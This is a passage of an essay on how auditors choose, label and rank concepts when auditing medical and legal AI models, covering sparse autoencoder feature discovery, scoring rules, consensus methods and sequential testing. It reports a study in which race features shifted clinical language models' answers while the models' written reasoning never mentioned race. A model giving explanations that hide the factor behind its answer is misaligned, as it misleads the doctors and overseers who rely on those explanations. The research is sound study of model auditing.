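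Lawyers may also disagree about what kind of concept to list. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) argues that no accepted legal theory explains how single words or sentences affect an outcome, and that lawyers in common-law countries such as the UK and India reason from whole earlier cases. Valvoda and Cotterell estimated how much each training case influenced a model's predictions and compared this with the precedents available to the judges, finding a highest correlation of 0.18. A barrister might reasonably ask an auditor to test a model's use of precedents before its use of facts.

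Valvoda and Cotterell also describe how precedents become partisan, as each side's lawyers draw analogies with cases their side won and look for differences from cases it lost. Lawyers would have the same reason to be selective about concepts. A lawyer for companies that sue over trade secrets would want to know whether a model detects security measures, but might not ask about reverse engineering. Prosecutors who have relied on a risk score have little reason to propose a concept that could reopen old cases, and defence lawyers have little reason to check that the score gives proper weight to previous convictions.

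Judges have no client, but they may use the tool themselves, and a judge who calls a factor improper may seem to have decided a point before the parties have argued it. Scholars have no client in the case either, and they did much of the sorting in the European studies. But the field is small enough that the same scholar sorted the words in one study and marked the cases in the next. None of these studies asked opposing lawyers to draw up rival lists, so nobody knows how much the lists would differ.

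One answer is to list both sides' concepts, because an audit can test whether a model relies on a concept before anyone agrees whether it should. CATO's 26 factors already cover both sides. An auditor using all of them could discover that a model responds strongly to facts that help plaintiffs and weakly to facts that help defendants, a weakness that might not show up if the audit used only the plaintiffs' 13.

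This is a good reason to include disputed concepts, but someone neutral is still needed. The two sides may accept the name "security measures" and disagree about whether a password counts, so they also have to agree on examples or have the auditor test two versions. Each side can also pad the list, and the extra tests would produce false alarms that anyone wanting to discredit the model could quote. In a criminal case, the defendant may not be able to afford an expert to propose anything. As with the cues that clinicians dispute, the list should record each disagreement, along with the legal basis for the concept.

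A joint list would also leave out signals that neither side has reason to think of. Neither the applicant nor the state would have named paragraph numbers or the word "represented", and the victim whose occupation changed the answer in the robbery case wasn't a party. As with clinicians, an auditor should therefore show lawyers from both sides the words that best predict the outcome, then ask them again.

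## Candidate concepts from developers and automated discovery

Clinicians and lawyers can often recognise a cue that a model shouldn't rely on once they see it, but they rarely know how a company built its model. The developer knows where the data came from, how people or software labelled it, what went wrong in testing and what changed between versions. Each of these can suggest concepts that an outsider probably wouldn't list. When the developer doesn't know what to look for either, automated tools can search the model's activations for candidates.

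### What only developers know

Hospitals differ in their cameras, patients and paperwork. If most of a developer's cancer images came from one clinic and most of its benign images from another, "clinic" belongs on the list of concepts to audit, along with anything in the images that identifies the clinic.

The way a developer obtains its labels can also create shortcuts. Many medical models learn from the diagnosis codes in hospital records. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Glyph*, a study of disease markers in clinical data, that staff may omit these codes, enter them late or pick the wrong one, and that institutions use them differently. A model trained on such codes may partly learn which patients a hospital codes thoroughly.

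Retraining can change the concepts a model uses, so an auditor who doesn't know about an update may go on testing the old model's concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) compared two image classifiers with the same design, one trained more extensively than the other. The less trained classifier used one mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the other had a separate concept for the dog.

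Developers have reasons to keep much of this to themselves:

| What the developer knows | Concepts it may suggest | Reasons to leave them out |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Hospital, court, camera | Trade secrets, patient privacy, doubts about permission to use the data |
| How people or software made the labels | Traces of treatment or paperwork | Poor labels cast doubt on the product's advertised accuracy |
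| Artefacts seen in testing | Ink, rulers, chest drains | The cost of retraining, and a written record that a claimant could use in court |
| What changed between versions | Whatever the update affected | A significant change can bring an older system under the AI Act |

These reasons follow from the developer's position, and outsiders can't easily measure how often developers act on them. The AI Act may discourage testing, since a developer that never tests for ink can at least say it knew of no such problem to disclose under Article 13. Secrecy and privacy are better reasons for withholding data than concepts, because a developer can tell an auditor that some training images contain rulers without sharing the images.

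Many developers also lack this knowledge because they build on other companies' models. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) studied medical search at the health-technology company Doctolib, using text models that others had made. They report that two of these models had undocumented training data. For one of those two, from Google, they could see only the final output, not the intermediate activations. The company selling a product may therefore know little more about the underlying model than the hospital buying it.

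### How automated discovery works

A search for unlisted concepts with a sparse autoencoder usually has five steps.

1. **Train or borrow an SAE.** *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview written for medicine, estimates that training one costs $1,000 to $4,000 in computing, and that trying several settings can easily cost more than $10,000. Borrowing is cheaper, but somebody must have published an SAE for the same model.
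2. **Run medical or legal material through the model and record the features.** A long document gives each feature a value at every word or word fragment. A common summary is the highest value, z_j(document) = max over t of z_j(t), where j is the feature and t the position in the text.
3. **Select features that predict something of interest.** This could be the model's output or a sensitive attribute such as race.
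4. **Label the selected features.** A person or a language model can do this, using each feature's strongest examples.
5. **Intervene.** The auditor strengthens or removes a feature and checks whether the output changes. Removing feature j turns the activations a into a − z_j d_j, where d_j is the direction that the SAE's decoder adds for that feature.

With automated discovery, the auditor doesn't have to name the cue in advance, but in the third step someone still has to decide what kind of cue to look for. A search for features that predict race, for example, needs patients' recorded race and can miss a feature that marks people who don't speak English.

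### Race in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) followed these steps with two small open language models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used a published SAE for each model and ran hospital discharge summaries through them. All the patients identified as Black or white, but only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

The researchers trained a classifier to predict race from the features, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The feature with the largest weight predicted race by itself with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. As expected, it fired on phrases such as "African American". It also fired on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Many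 auditors would have put "race" on a concept list, but few would have thought to check whether the model linked it with incarceration.

To find out whether the feature affected the output, the researchers gave the models 500 summaries and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and give their reasons. The researchers then strengthened the feature:

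z′ = z + α · z_max

where z is the feature's value, z_max is the largest value of any feature for that input, and α sets the strength. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger, or 51 and 80 percentage points. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by only −0.01 and 0.09.

Race never appeared as a factor in the models' written reasoning. In one example, the smaller model switched its answer from "no" to "yes", and its explanation listed the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor who read that explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race had changed the answer.

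The increases of 0.51 and 0.80 show how much the feature can change the assessment under strong steering, not how much a real patient's race changes it. The researchers chose α on a separate set of notes, favouring values that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent.

Removing the feature worked well in a simple task. When asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made 88% of them Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%.

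In more realistic tasks, the researchers gave the models the same case twice, describing the patient once as Black and once as white. The models had to judge whether the patient was at risk of a particular condition or should receive pain relief. The stated race shifted the models' preference between "yes" and "no" in all five combinations of task and model. The researchers had identified seven race-related features in one model and nine in the other. Removing all of them slightly narrowed the gap in two combinations and made no difference in three. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four, although it overcorrected in the cocaine task.

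Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in real notes, race may be spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. A removal test can therefore miss a dependence that a counterfactual edit detects. An auditor who only removed the race features would probably have concluded that race hardly affected the model's answers, but changing one word in the note showed that it did.

### Unknown concepts and known ones

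In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if simpler methods are better for acting on known ones. They are responding to two large studies. In one, classifiers that used SAE features did no better across 113 tasks than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In the other, simple methods beat an SAE at detecting 500 concepts, and plain instructions beat it at getting a model to include a given concept in its answers.

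Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations. A linear probe reads the activations directly, so it can use that information, but it can't propose candidate concepts. Once a researcher has picked a candidate from an SAE's features, they can label data for that concept and test it without the SAE, which lets them catch an unreliable feature. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher couldn't have named the answer beforehand. For example, incarceration is a familiar concept, but researchers had to discover its link with race inside the model.

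*Glyph* supports the claim about discovery. Holland and colleagues trained SAEs on abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and tested 4,285 features against 141 later diagnoses. To limit false alarms across so many comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.05/604,185, or about 0.00000008, and 397 features predicted at least one diagnosis at this level. Of the associations, 69% held up in other patients from the same site and 74% at a second site, compared with 49% and 64% for standard categories of diagnosis codes.

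In *Glyph*, nearly half of the imaging concepts that predicted disease were not consistently documented in the radiologists' reports, so an auditor who drew concepts only from those reports could miss them. But *Glyph* looked for signs of future disease, and it doesn't establish that any diagnostic product relies on those signs.

A chest X-ray experiment comes closer to an audit. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, assembled training images in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then scored each feature from 0 to 10 on how much it reflected something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. It identified features for drains, heart monitor leads,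 text printed on the image and strips of border, without seeing any labels for drains.

The researchers used the 38 highest-scoring features to sort more X-rays, found the directions in activation space that separated the sorted images, and trained the classifier not to rely on those directions. Accuracy on whichever combination of collapsed lung and drain the classifier handled worst rose from 33.3% to about the 56.0% achieved with balanced training data, and several versions of the method exceeded that.

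The search had help from the language model's instructions, which mentioned medical equipment, and from the researchers, who tuned their settings on images that did have drain labels. With only 25 test patients in each combination, one patient changes the score by four percentage points. Still, a list based on diagnostic signs leaves out cues such as heart-monitor leads and border strips.

Fel and colleagues also used their SAE much as Peng and colleagues recommend. They used it to find candidate concepts, then did the rest of the analysis with a simpler calculation on the original activations. An auditor can likewise search with an SAE, then test each finding with a probe, a removal test or an edit. None of these medical studies compared SAEs with the cheaper method of showing clinicians altered images or grouped errors, so there is no evidence yet that an SAE search could replace it.

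Dreyer and colleagues' tool, SemanticLens, combines a list of concepts with an automated search. It examines individual neurons, each of which produces one of a layer's activations. The tool collects the images that most strongly activate each neuron, and a second model trained on images and text matches those images to written concepts. In a melanoma classifier, it found neurons that respond to measuring scales, blue plasters and red skin. The classifier treated red skin and plasters as evidence against melanoma.

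The researchers had listed those concepts beforehand, drawing on artefacts reported in earlier studies. A person has to inspect any neuron that matches nothing on the list. In a general image classifier, inspecting unmatched neurons revealed that palm trees and watermarks contributed to recognising an ox.

The melanoma results also show how incomplete such a search can be. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer because their labels matched artefacts, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy by more than 20%. Retraining the classifier on images with artificial artefacts worked much better, but it requires the training data, which an outside auditor seldom has.

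### Labelling is also choosing

An auditor faced with thousands of features will usually search their labels, so a misleading label can hide a concept as effectively as leaving it off the list. Ahsan and Wallace found that one feature in the smaller Gemma model had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". The label was based on examples from general text, such as passages about replacing computer drives. In discharge summaries, the same feature fired on heart-valve replacements and tube changes. Another feature, labelled as concerning highway development, fired on words such as "bypass" and had to do with blood vessels and dialysis, so an auditor searching the labels for surgical concepts would have skipped both.

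The researchers had a language model write new labels from clinical text. For each feature, they gave it the ten passages with the highest activation and ten where the feature was inactive. The new labels were more sensible, but ten strong examples may not show everything a feature responds to. If a feature's top passages all contain "African American", the model might label it "race", and an auditor would have to read further down the ranking to discover that the feature also responds to mentions of cocaine.

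People don't always agree on a label either. The medical overview gives the hypothetical example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", which are different diagnoses. The overview recommends recording such disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. Official categories can't always settle them. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a model trained on health records organised clinical concepts differently from the International Classification of Diseases.

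Some features may have no clear meaning to label. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, studied a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes. They showed medical experts four words that strongly activated a feature, with some surrounding text, and one unrelated word. The experts identified the unrelated word for 49% of the features from one type of SAE, 56% from another, and 44% when the researchers used random directions instead of features. Guessing would give 20%.

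More recent labels look better, at least for the clearest features. Bouchacourt and Brison asked five clinicians to predict from a feature's machine-written label whether it would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the 3,072-feature dictionary. In a broader automated test, a language model's predictions correlated at 0.44 with the features' activity on the medical texts used for training. The correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections. An auditor should therefore check labels on text from the hospital or court that uses the model.

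### Who checks the language model

A language model can also decide which concepts are legitimate. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, trained models to predict from discharge notes whether an intensive-care patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They wanted to stop the models from relying on paperwork artefacts, such as templates and separators. Google's small language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the ten passages where each feature was strongest, described the concept, and judged whether it was an artefact and whether it was related to mortality.

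Mu and Chen ran this procedure three times. They suppressed a feature during training only if all three runs classified it as an artefact of formatting or of removing patients' names, and as unrelated to mortality. The three runs agreed about artefacts for 88% to 93% of features. But all three used the same language model, so their agreement shows that its judgements were consistent, but not that they were correct.

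The effect on accuracy is a partial check. In one set-up, suppressing the artefact features improved predictions, while suppressing an equal number of mortality-related features made them worse. Across all the set-ups, the method usually beat ordinary training, though not on every measure. However, all the notes came from one institution, where a template can predict death as reliably as a symptom, so better accuracy there can't show that each suppressed feature was meaningless.

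No clinician validated the labels, as Mu and Chen acknowledge. They warn that features of paperwork and workflow may carry valid clinical information or correlate with demographic groups. For example, a language model could treat a template for patients going to a nursing home as formatting, while a doctor could infer from it that the patient is frail. They call for experts to review the suppressed features and for separate tests on different groups of patients before any clinical use. Reviewers would need to see the passages behind each label, because a clinician who sees only the word "template" can't tell what information the model has lost.

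## Ranking the candidates within a budget, and ranking them again after deployment

Clinicians, lawyers, developers and automated searches will together propose more concepts than an audit can test. Someone then has to decide whether an orange sticker or a patient's race deserves the analyst's next three days. One way to compare them is to estimate how much harm each test could be expected to uncover:

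value = p × h × d

Here p is the chance that the model wrongly relies on the concept, h is the harm this would do in a year, and d is the chance that the audit would detect it. For a concept the model should use, such as the blue-whitish veil, p is the chance that the model ignores it or weighs it in the wrong direction.

The first two terms are standard. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The FDA also includes consequences in its two-axis grid, but the grid ranks whole products rather than the concepts inside them.

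The third term resembles one used in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which hospitals borrowed from engineering. A team lists what could go wrong in a process, scores each failure for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives an example for a medical AI system. A faulty prediction caused by an unstable model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, and one caused by a hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5.

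Failures that are hard to detect rank higher in FMEA because the team wants to know where to add safeguards, but they rank lower in an audit because days spent on a test that can't find the fault are wasted. A dangerous concept can therefore come last in an audit because nobody has a good test for it.

Multiplying FMEA scores treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a 4, which isn't necessarily true. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that scales and definitions varied between studies, and it advises against analysing the collected scores. An auditor should therefore use real probabilities for p and d, and state the unit of h.

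### Who can estimate each term

The developer is best placed to estimate p because it can count how many melanoma pictures in the training data show ink. But a low p keeps a concept off the list, so the auditor should ask for the counts and estimate p independently. Published audits of similar models and a quick behavioural test can help.

Estimating h requires knowing how many people the fault would affect and how badly. The hospital or court that uses the model can count its cases. The people affected often know best how bad the result is, and professionals can misjudge it. *It's not evidence, it's insight* reports interviews with committee members at NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. In one appraisal, patients with psoriasis pointed out that trials often measured the percentage reduction in affected skin, whereas patients cared about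 whether the psoriasis was visible. Clinicians are still needed to judge consequences that patients can't easily judge themselves, such as how a three-month delay in removing a melanoma affects survival.

The auditor should estimate d and the number of days, since an auditor can measure d by running the audit on models with known faults. An auditor who sells a particular method has a reason to overstate d, so the auditor should report that measurement with the estimate.

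### An invented example

Suppose a hospital has six analyst days to audit a melanoma tool. All the numbers below are invented. One unit of h is as bad as ten unnecessary biopsies, and the hospital has converted other harms, such as missed cancers, to the same scale.

| Concept | p | h | d | Value | Analyst days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin markings | 0.4 | 10 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Clinic of origin | 0.5 | 6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2 |
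| Skin tone | 0.3 | 20 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.1 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 4 |

Skin markings and skin tone have the same value, but testing skin tone uses the whole budget. Skin markings and clinic of origin together take five days and have a total value of 6.0, higher than any other combination within the budget. The auditor can compare every combination when the list is this short. Sorting by value per day is a reasonable shortcut for longer lists, though it can leave days unused.

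Now suppose the hospital decides that harm to an underserved group should count three times as much, and that the harm from wrongly relying on skin tone falls on such a group. The value of testing skin tone rises to 0.3 × 60 × 0.6 = 10.8, and testing it alone becomes the best use of the budget. Any weight above about 1.7 would have had the same result. Whoever sets the weight can therefore completely change which concepts are audited, even when nobody has learned anything new about the model.

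There are two kinds of argument for such a weight. One is that the same error does more damage in this group, for example because its members see a dermatologist less often, so a missed melanoma goes unnoticed for longer. That is a factual claim, and if it's true it belongs in h, where someone can check it. The other is that people who already receive worse care have a stronger claim to protection. Data can't settle that, so the hospital should publish the weight separately and name whoever chose it. Mixing the two arguments makes it easy to count the same disadvantage twice.

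The ranking is also sensitive to p. Even without a weight, skin tone would rank first if p were above 0.5 instead of 0.3, and few people could confidently tell those two values apart. If p could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the value of skin tone ranges from 1.2 to 7.2, and it must exceed 6.0 to rank first. In that case, a day spent narrowing the range for p may be more useful than a day spent on a full test.

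The budget is also a choice. With 11 days, the hospital could test all three leading concepts and wouldn't need to argue about the weight. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, from a British radiotherapy centre, notes that some teams act on only the top 5% of the risks they identify and others act on all of them, probably because they have different amounts of time and money.

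### When the parties disagree about harm

In court, the parties may agree about the model but disagree about h. In another invented example, a neural network reads case files and advises on whether to release a defendant before trial. The court has the budget for one test. The defence worries that the model relies on the defendant's neighbourhood (p = 0.4, d = 0.7), which could keep people in jail needlessly. The prosecution worries that the model gives too little weight to missed court dates (p = 0.2, d = 0.9), which could lead to the release of people who then disappear.

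The defence sets h at 20 for neighbourhood and 5 for missed dates, which gives values of 5.6 and 0.9. The prosecution reverses the two settings and gets 1.4 and 3.6. Both calculations are sound, but each ranks that side's own concern first.

Averaging the two sides' figures gives an h of 12.5 for both concepts, and neighbourhood wins by 3.5 to 2.25. But averaging lets a side gain by exaggerating. If the prosecution raised its figure for missed dates from 20 to 60, the average would be 32.5 and missed dates would win with 5.85. Giving each side the same fixed number of points to divide among the concepts limits this, because a side that puts more on one concept has less for the others. The court would still have to decide whether the two sides should get equal numbers of points.

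### What a long list costs

Adding concepts costs more than analyst time. Suppose an audit tests 20 concepts at the customary 5% level and the model relies on none of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a concept counts as a finding only if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the model doesn't use the concept, and is unrelated to the p in the scoring rule. The *Glyph* study applied the same correction to its 604,185 comparisons.

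The stricter threshold makes real faults harder to find. A standard two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a certain effect at the 5% level has only about a 41% chance at the 0.25% level. In the scoring rule, d roughly halves for every concept on the list. So a party that pads the list with unlikely concepts weakens the tests of the concepts its opponent cares about, even if the auditor corrects properly for false alarms.

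Holm's method recovers some of the loss with the same guarantee. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. If an audit of two concepts gives p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, Bonferroni accepts only the first, because both have to be below 0.025. Holm accepts both, because the second only has to be below 0.05.

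A short main list of concepts with a strict correction for multiple comparisons, both fixed before the audit begins, is usually better than a long list. The auditor can explore other concepts more loosely, as long as they retest any result on new data before calling it a finding.

Testing concepts picked at random from those that missed the cut is also worth a few days. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which concerns audits inside AI companies, calculates that if a quarter of the audited items would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). Concept tests also miss some faults, so if d is 0.6, the chance for 17 concepts falls to 94%. If only one concept in 20 hides a fault, even perfect tests would need 90 picks to reach 99%. Random picks therefore can't replace the ranking, but they are a useful check on it,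 because if concepts from the bottom of the list turn out to be faults as often as those at the top, the estimates of p are poor.

### How medicine agrees on what to measure

Clinical researchers have had a similar problem. A trial can't measure everything that might happen to a patient, and if every trial measures different outcomes, nobody can compare the results. Researchers therefore agree on a core outcome set, a minimum list of outcomes that every trial in a particular area should measure. *The COMET Handbook*, the main guide to developing these sets, reports that 108 of 127 projects under way in April 2016 used a Delphi survey, a method developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s.

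A Delphi survey for a core outcome set typically works as follows:

1. The organisers draw up a long list from published studies and, ideally, interviews with patients.
2. Participants score each outcome from 1 to 9, where 7 to 9 means critical and 1 to 3 means of limited importance. They can also suggest missing outcomes.
3. They see how others scored, without names, and score again. There are usually two or three rounds.
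4. An outcome passes if it meets a threshold that the organisers set in advance. A common one requires at least 70% of participants to score it 7 to 9 and no more than 15% to score it 1 to 3.
5. Representatives of each group meet to discuss the results and settle the final list.

Anonymity stops a senior surgeon from dominating the discussion, at least until the meeting. But the result depends heavily on how the organisers combine the groups' scores. In a study of gout that pooled everyone's scores, 26 of the participants were rheumatologists and three came from industry, so the rheumatologists' views were bound to prevail. The handbook says that organisers could weight the groups, but that there is no guidance on what weights to use. Having equal numbers in each group doesn't solve the problem either. Patients gave higher average scores than professionals in three studies, so they would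 have more influence on a pooled total.

If the groups are kept separate, a rule must set how many of them have to agree. *Core Outcome Set-STAndards for Development* (Kirkham, Davis and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 250 people about minimum standards for these projects and required 70% support in every group. That requirement lets one group block what matters most to another. Accepting anything that passes in a single group avoids this but can produce a very long list. In *A Core Outcome Set for Stillbirth Care*, the planned rule would have sent more than 77 outcomes to the final meetings, so the organisers raised the threshold from 70% to 75% after seeing the scores. Their protocol had allowed for a tighter rule, which makes the change easier to defend, but an auditor should specify the exact fallback in advance.

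In a study of pain, an outcome passed if it met the 70% and 15% thresholds among both patients and clinicians, or if at least 90% of either group called it critical. Applied to a concept list, this sensible compromise would let patients include a concept that clinicians think unimportant, if at least 90% of patients call it critical.

Delphi surveys are less good at making people choose, because nobody has to give up one outcome to give another a score of 9. *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development* compared two kinds of feedback in a randomised study, and participants in both groups prioritised more items in the second round than in the first. Participants also drop out. In a survey on oesophageal cancer surgery, 15% of professionals and 17% of patients left after the first round. If those who leave are the ones who disagree, the results will overstate how much the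 original group agreed.

An Irish study, *Identifying and measuring important outcomes for evaluating the impact of pharmacist prescribing*, shows one way to separate h from d. One panel rated how important each outcome was, and a panel enlarged with experts on health data considered whether existing records could measure it. Similarly, a patient could judge the harm of a missed melanoma without guessing how well a linear probe works.

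### Partnerships of patients and clinicians

Since 2004, the James Lind Alliance (2021), a British non-profit initiative, has brought patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. A first survey collects questions, and an information specialist merges them and checks that research hasn't already answered them. In a second survey, people typically pick their top ten. About 25 questions then go to a workshop of 12 to 30 people, who rank them in small mixed groups with neutral facilitators.

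The organisers total patients' and clinicians' scores separately, turn each group's totals into a ranking, and combine the two rankings, so 50 patients have as much influence as 500 clinicians. Drug companies have no vote, and neither do researchers who aren't also patients, carers or clinicians, because they already have other ways to influence research. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could supply evidence for p but would have no vote on h.

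Even with equal weighting, a combined ranking can push one group's concerns far down the list. In the partnership on type 2 diabetes, more than 1,500 people chose from 114 questions, and the priorities of patients and professionals differed so much that the organisers gave up on a combined ranking. They shortlisted the top questions of each group, 23 in all. They then checked the top ten of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents and added one question that was missing. This had roughly the same effect as the threefold weight in the melanoma example, but it guaranteed places on the shortlist instead of multiplying scores. Guaranteed places are easier to explain to the public, and organisers don't have to justify a particular weight.

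The process takes 12 to 18 months and 80 days or more of work: about 10 days from an adviser, 20 to 30 from the information specialist and at least one day a week from a coordinator. That is far too much for a six-day audit, so it would make sense for a professional body or regulator to do it once for each kind of tool, such as melanoma classifiers, and let individual hospitals adjust the result. The Alliance also accepts that different people on a different day might produce a different top ten.

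### Whether it matters who is asked

There is good evidence that researchers left to themselves choose differently than patients and clinicians do. *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with trials registered in the UK over a similar period. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials.

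Commercial interest can explain only part of the gap, since non-commercial researchers also favoured drugs. Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions never occur to researchers, and that drugs are easier to test than, say, physiotherapy. An auditor may drift in the same way towards concepts that have a high d and take few days to audit, such as ink, and keep putting off the difficult ones.

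That comparison combined patients with clinicians. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that only about 20% of clinical research addressed the top ten priorities of patients on or nearing dialysis and their caregivers, and that four of the ten received almost no attention.

Omissions can last for years. Rheumatoid arthritis trials long overlooked fatigue, although it is extremely important to many patients and discovering it required no new technology. According to *Assessing fatigue in women over 50 years with rheumatoid arthritis*, an international conference on outcome measures formally recognised its importance in 2002 and in 2007 recommended that trials measure it.

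None of these studies concerns AI audits, so they can't show that patients would choose better concepts than experts. But they give reason to doubt that experts acting on patients' behalf would choose the concepts patients would choose themselves.

### What courts would have to change

Patients and clinicians mostly both want the patient to get better, but prosecutors and defendants want different things. A rule that requires 70% support in every group would therefore let either side veto any concept that might embarrass it. A court would do better to guarantee each side some places on the list, as the diabetes partnership did, and to let both sides rank what remains.

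The law also puts some concepts beyond a vote. If a court may not consider race, a majority can't decide that testing for it is unimportant. Those concepts should go on the list first, and the participants should rank the others.

Recruitment would need more care than in medicine. A defendant with an open case might say something about the harm of detention that a prosecutor could use, so the organisers should look for people whose cases are over, as well as victims and families. A sitting judge who votes on whether a factor matters may later have to rule on it, so retired judges are a safer choice. The work would also have to finish before the court buys the tool, because a trial can't be delayed for 18 months while the list is made.

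The closest existing example may be a partnership on forensic mental health and neurodiversity, for which the James Lind Alliance has invited questions about offending behaviour. The partnership sets priorities for research rather than audits, but its organisers will have to solve some of the same problems of trust and recruitment.

### When to rank again

The first audit changes the ranking by itself. If a test with a detection rate of d finds nothing, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the new probability that the model relies on the concept is

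p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In the melanoma example, a clean result would lower p for skin markings from 0.4 to about 0.06, and for clinic of origin from 0.5 to about 0.17. Their combined value would fall from 6.0 to about 1.4, and skin tone, still at 3.6, would be next even without a special weight. Without that weight, a hospital that audits every year would therefore make patients with darker skin wait longer for the skin tone test, and a hospital that audits only once would never run it.

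Other events should reopen the ranking before the next scheduled audit:

| Event | Terms that change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | p and d | The model may have learned new cues, and old probes may no longer fit its activations |
| New underlying model | p, d and analyst days | Earlier results may not carry over, and the new supplier may give less access |
| New site | h, and often d | Patients and case numbers differ, and example images from the old cameras may not suit the new ones |
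| Incident | p, sometimes h | The error is evidence about what the model relies on and how much damage it does |
| Change in law | p or h | A permitted factor may become a forbidden one, or a harm may gain legal weight |

An incident can quickly change the ranking. Suppose a clinic reports several missed melanomas in patients with darker skin, and such a cluster is four times as likely if the model wrongly relies on skin tone as it is otherwise. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7 to 1.2/0.7, so p is now about 0.63. The value of skin tone becomes 7.6, above the 6.0 for markings and clinic. This update depends on somebody collecting the reports. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues for monitoring medical AI the way regulators monitor drugs after approval, when larger and more varied groups of patients use them. The EU's AI Act will require monitoring plans that could provide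 some of the same evidence.

A change in policy can affect the ranking weights as well as the law. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and the agency is revising it. A hospital that cited the framework to justify a weight for underserved patients may need another justification, although its duties under civil-rights law don't depend on the framework.

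A list of triggers helps only if staff have time to act on them. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 risk assessments and completed eight, while seven others failed because the participants had no time. Of the eight completed, four concerned a new process, three a recent change and only one a reported adverse event. The person in charge of the unit or process always decided whether to go ahead, and in three cases that person thought the assessment unnecessary. A hospital should therefore reserve some analyst days for unplanned audits and let someone other than the model's owner decide when to use them.

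Frequent retesting makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests one harmless concept every month at the 5% level, on new data each time, the chance of a false alarm within a year is 46%. Sequential methods set a stricter standard that stays valid however often the auditor checks the results. In one common version, the auditor starts with an imaginary pound and bets on each new observation that the model is at fault. If the model is not at fault, the chance of ever reaching 20 pounds is at most 5%, so reaching 20 counts as a finding. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of betting and lets the auditor choose the next group of cases based on the results so far. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests whether a disparity exceeds a set tolerance rather than whether it is zero. The tolerance matters for a model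 with thousands of cases a month, because with enough data even a trivial dependence becomes statistically significant. Both methods test for differences between groups, so an auditor would have to adapt them to other concepts.

### Recording what nobody can test yet

Some concepts matter a great deal but have a d close to zero because there are no labelled examples, no access to the activations or no suitable method. Suppose a hospital thinks its model may rely on whether a patient needed an interpreter, with p at 0.3 and h at 30, but its records don't show who needed one. The concept's value is zero, although its expected harm, p × h, is 9. The highest expected harm in the melanoma example, before weighting, is 6, for skin tone.

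Core outcome sets have the same difficulty. *Core outcome sets and trials of nutrition and metabolism interventions* describes a set called CONCISE, whose developers classed infection as essential but couldn't agree on how to measure it.

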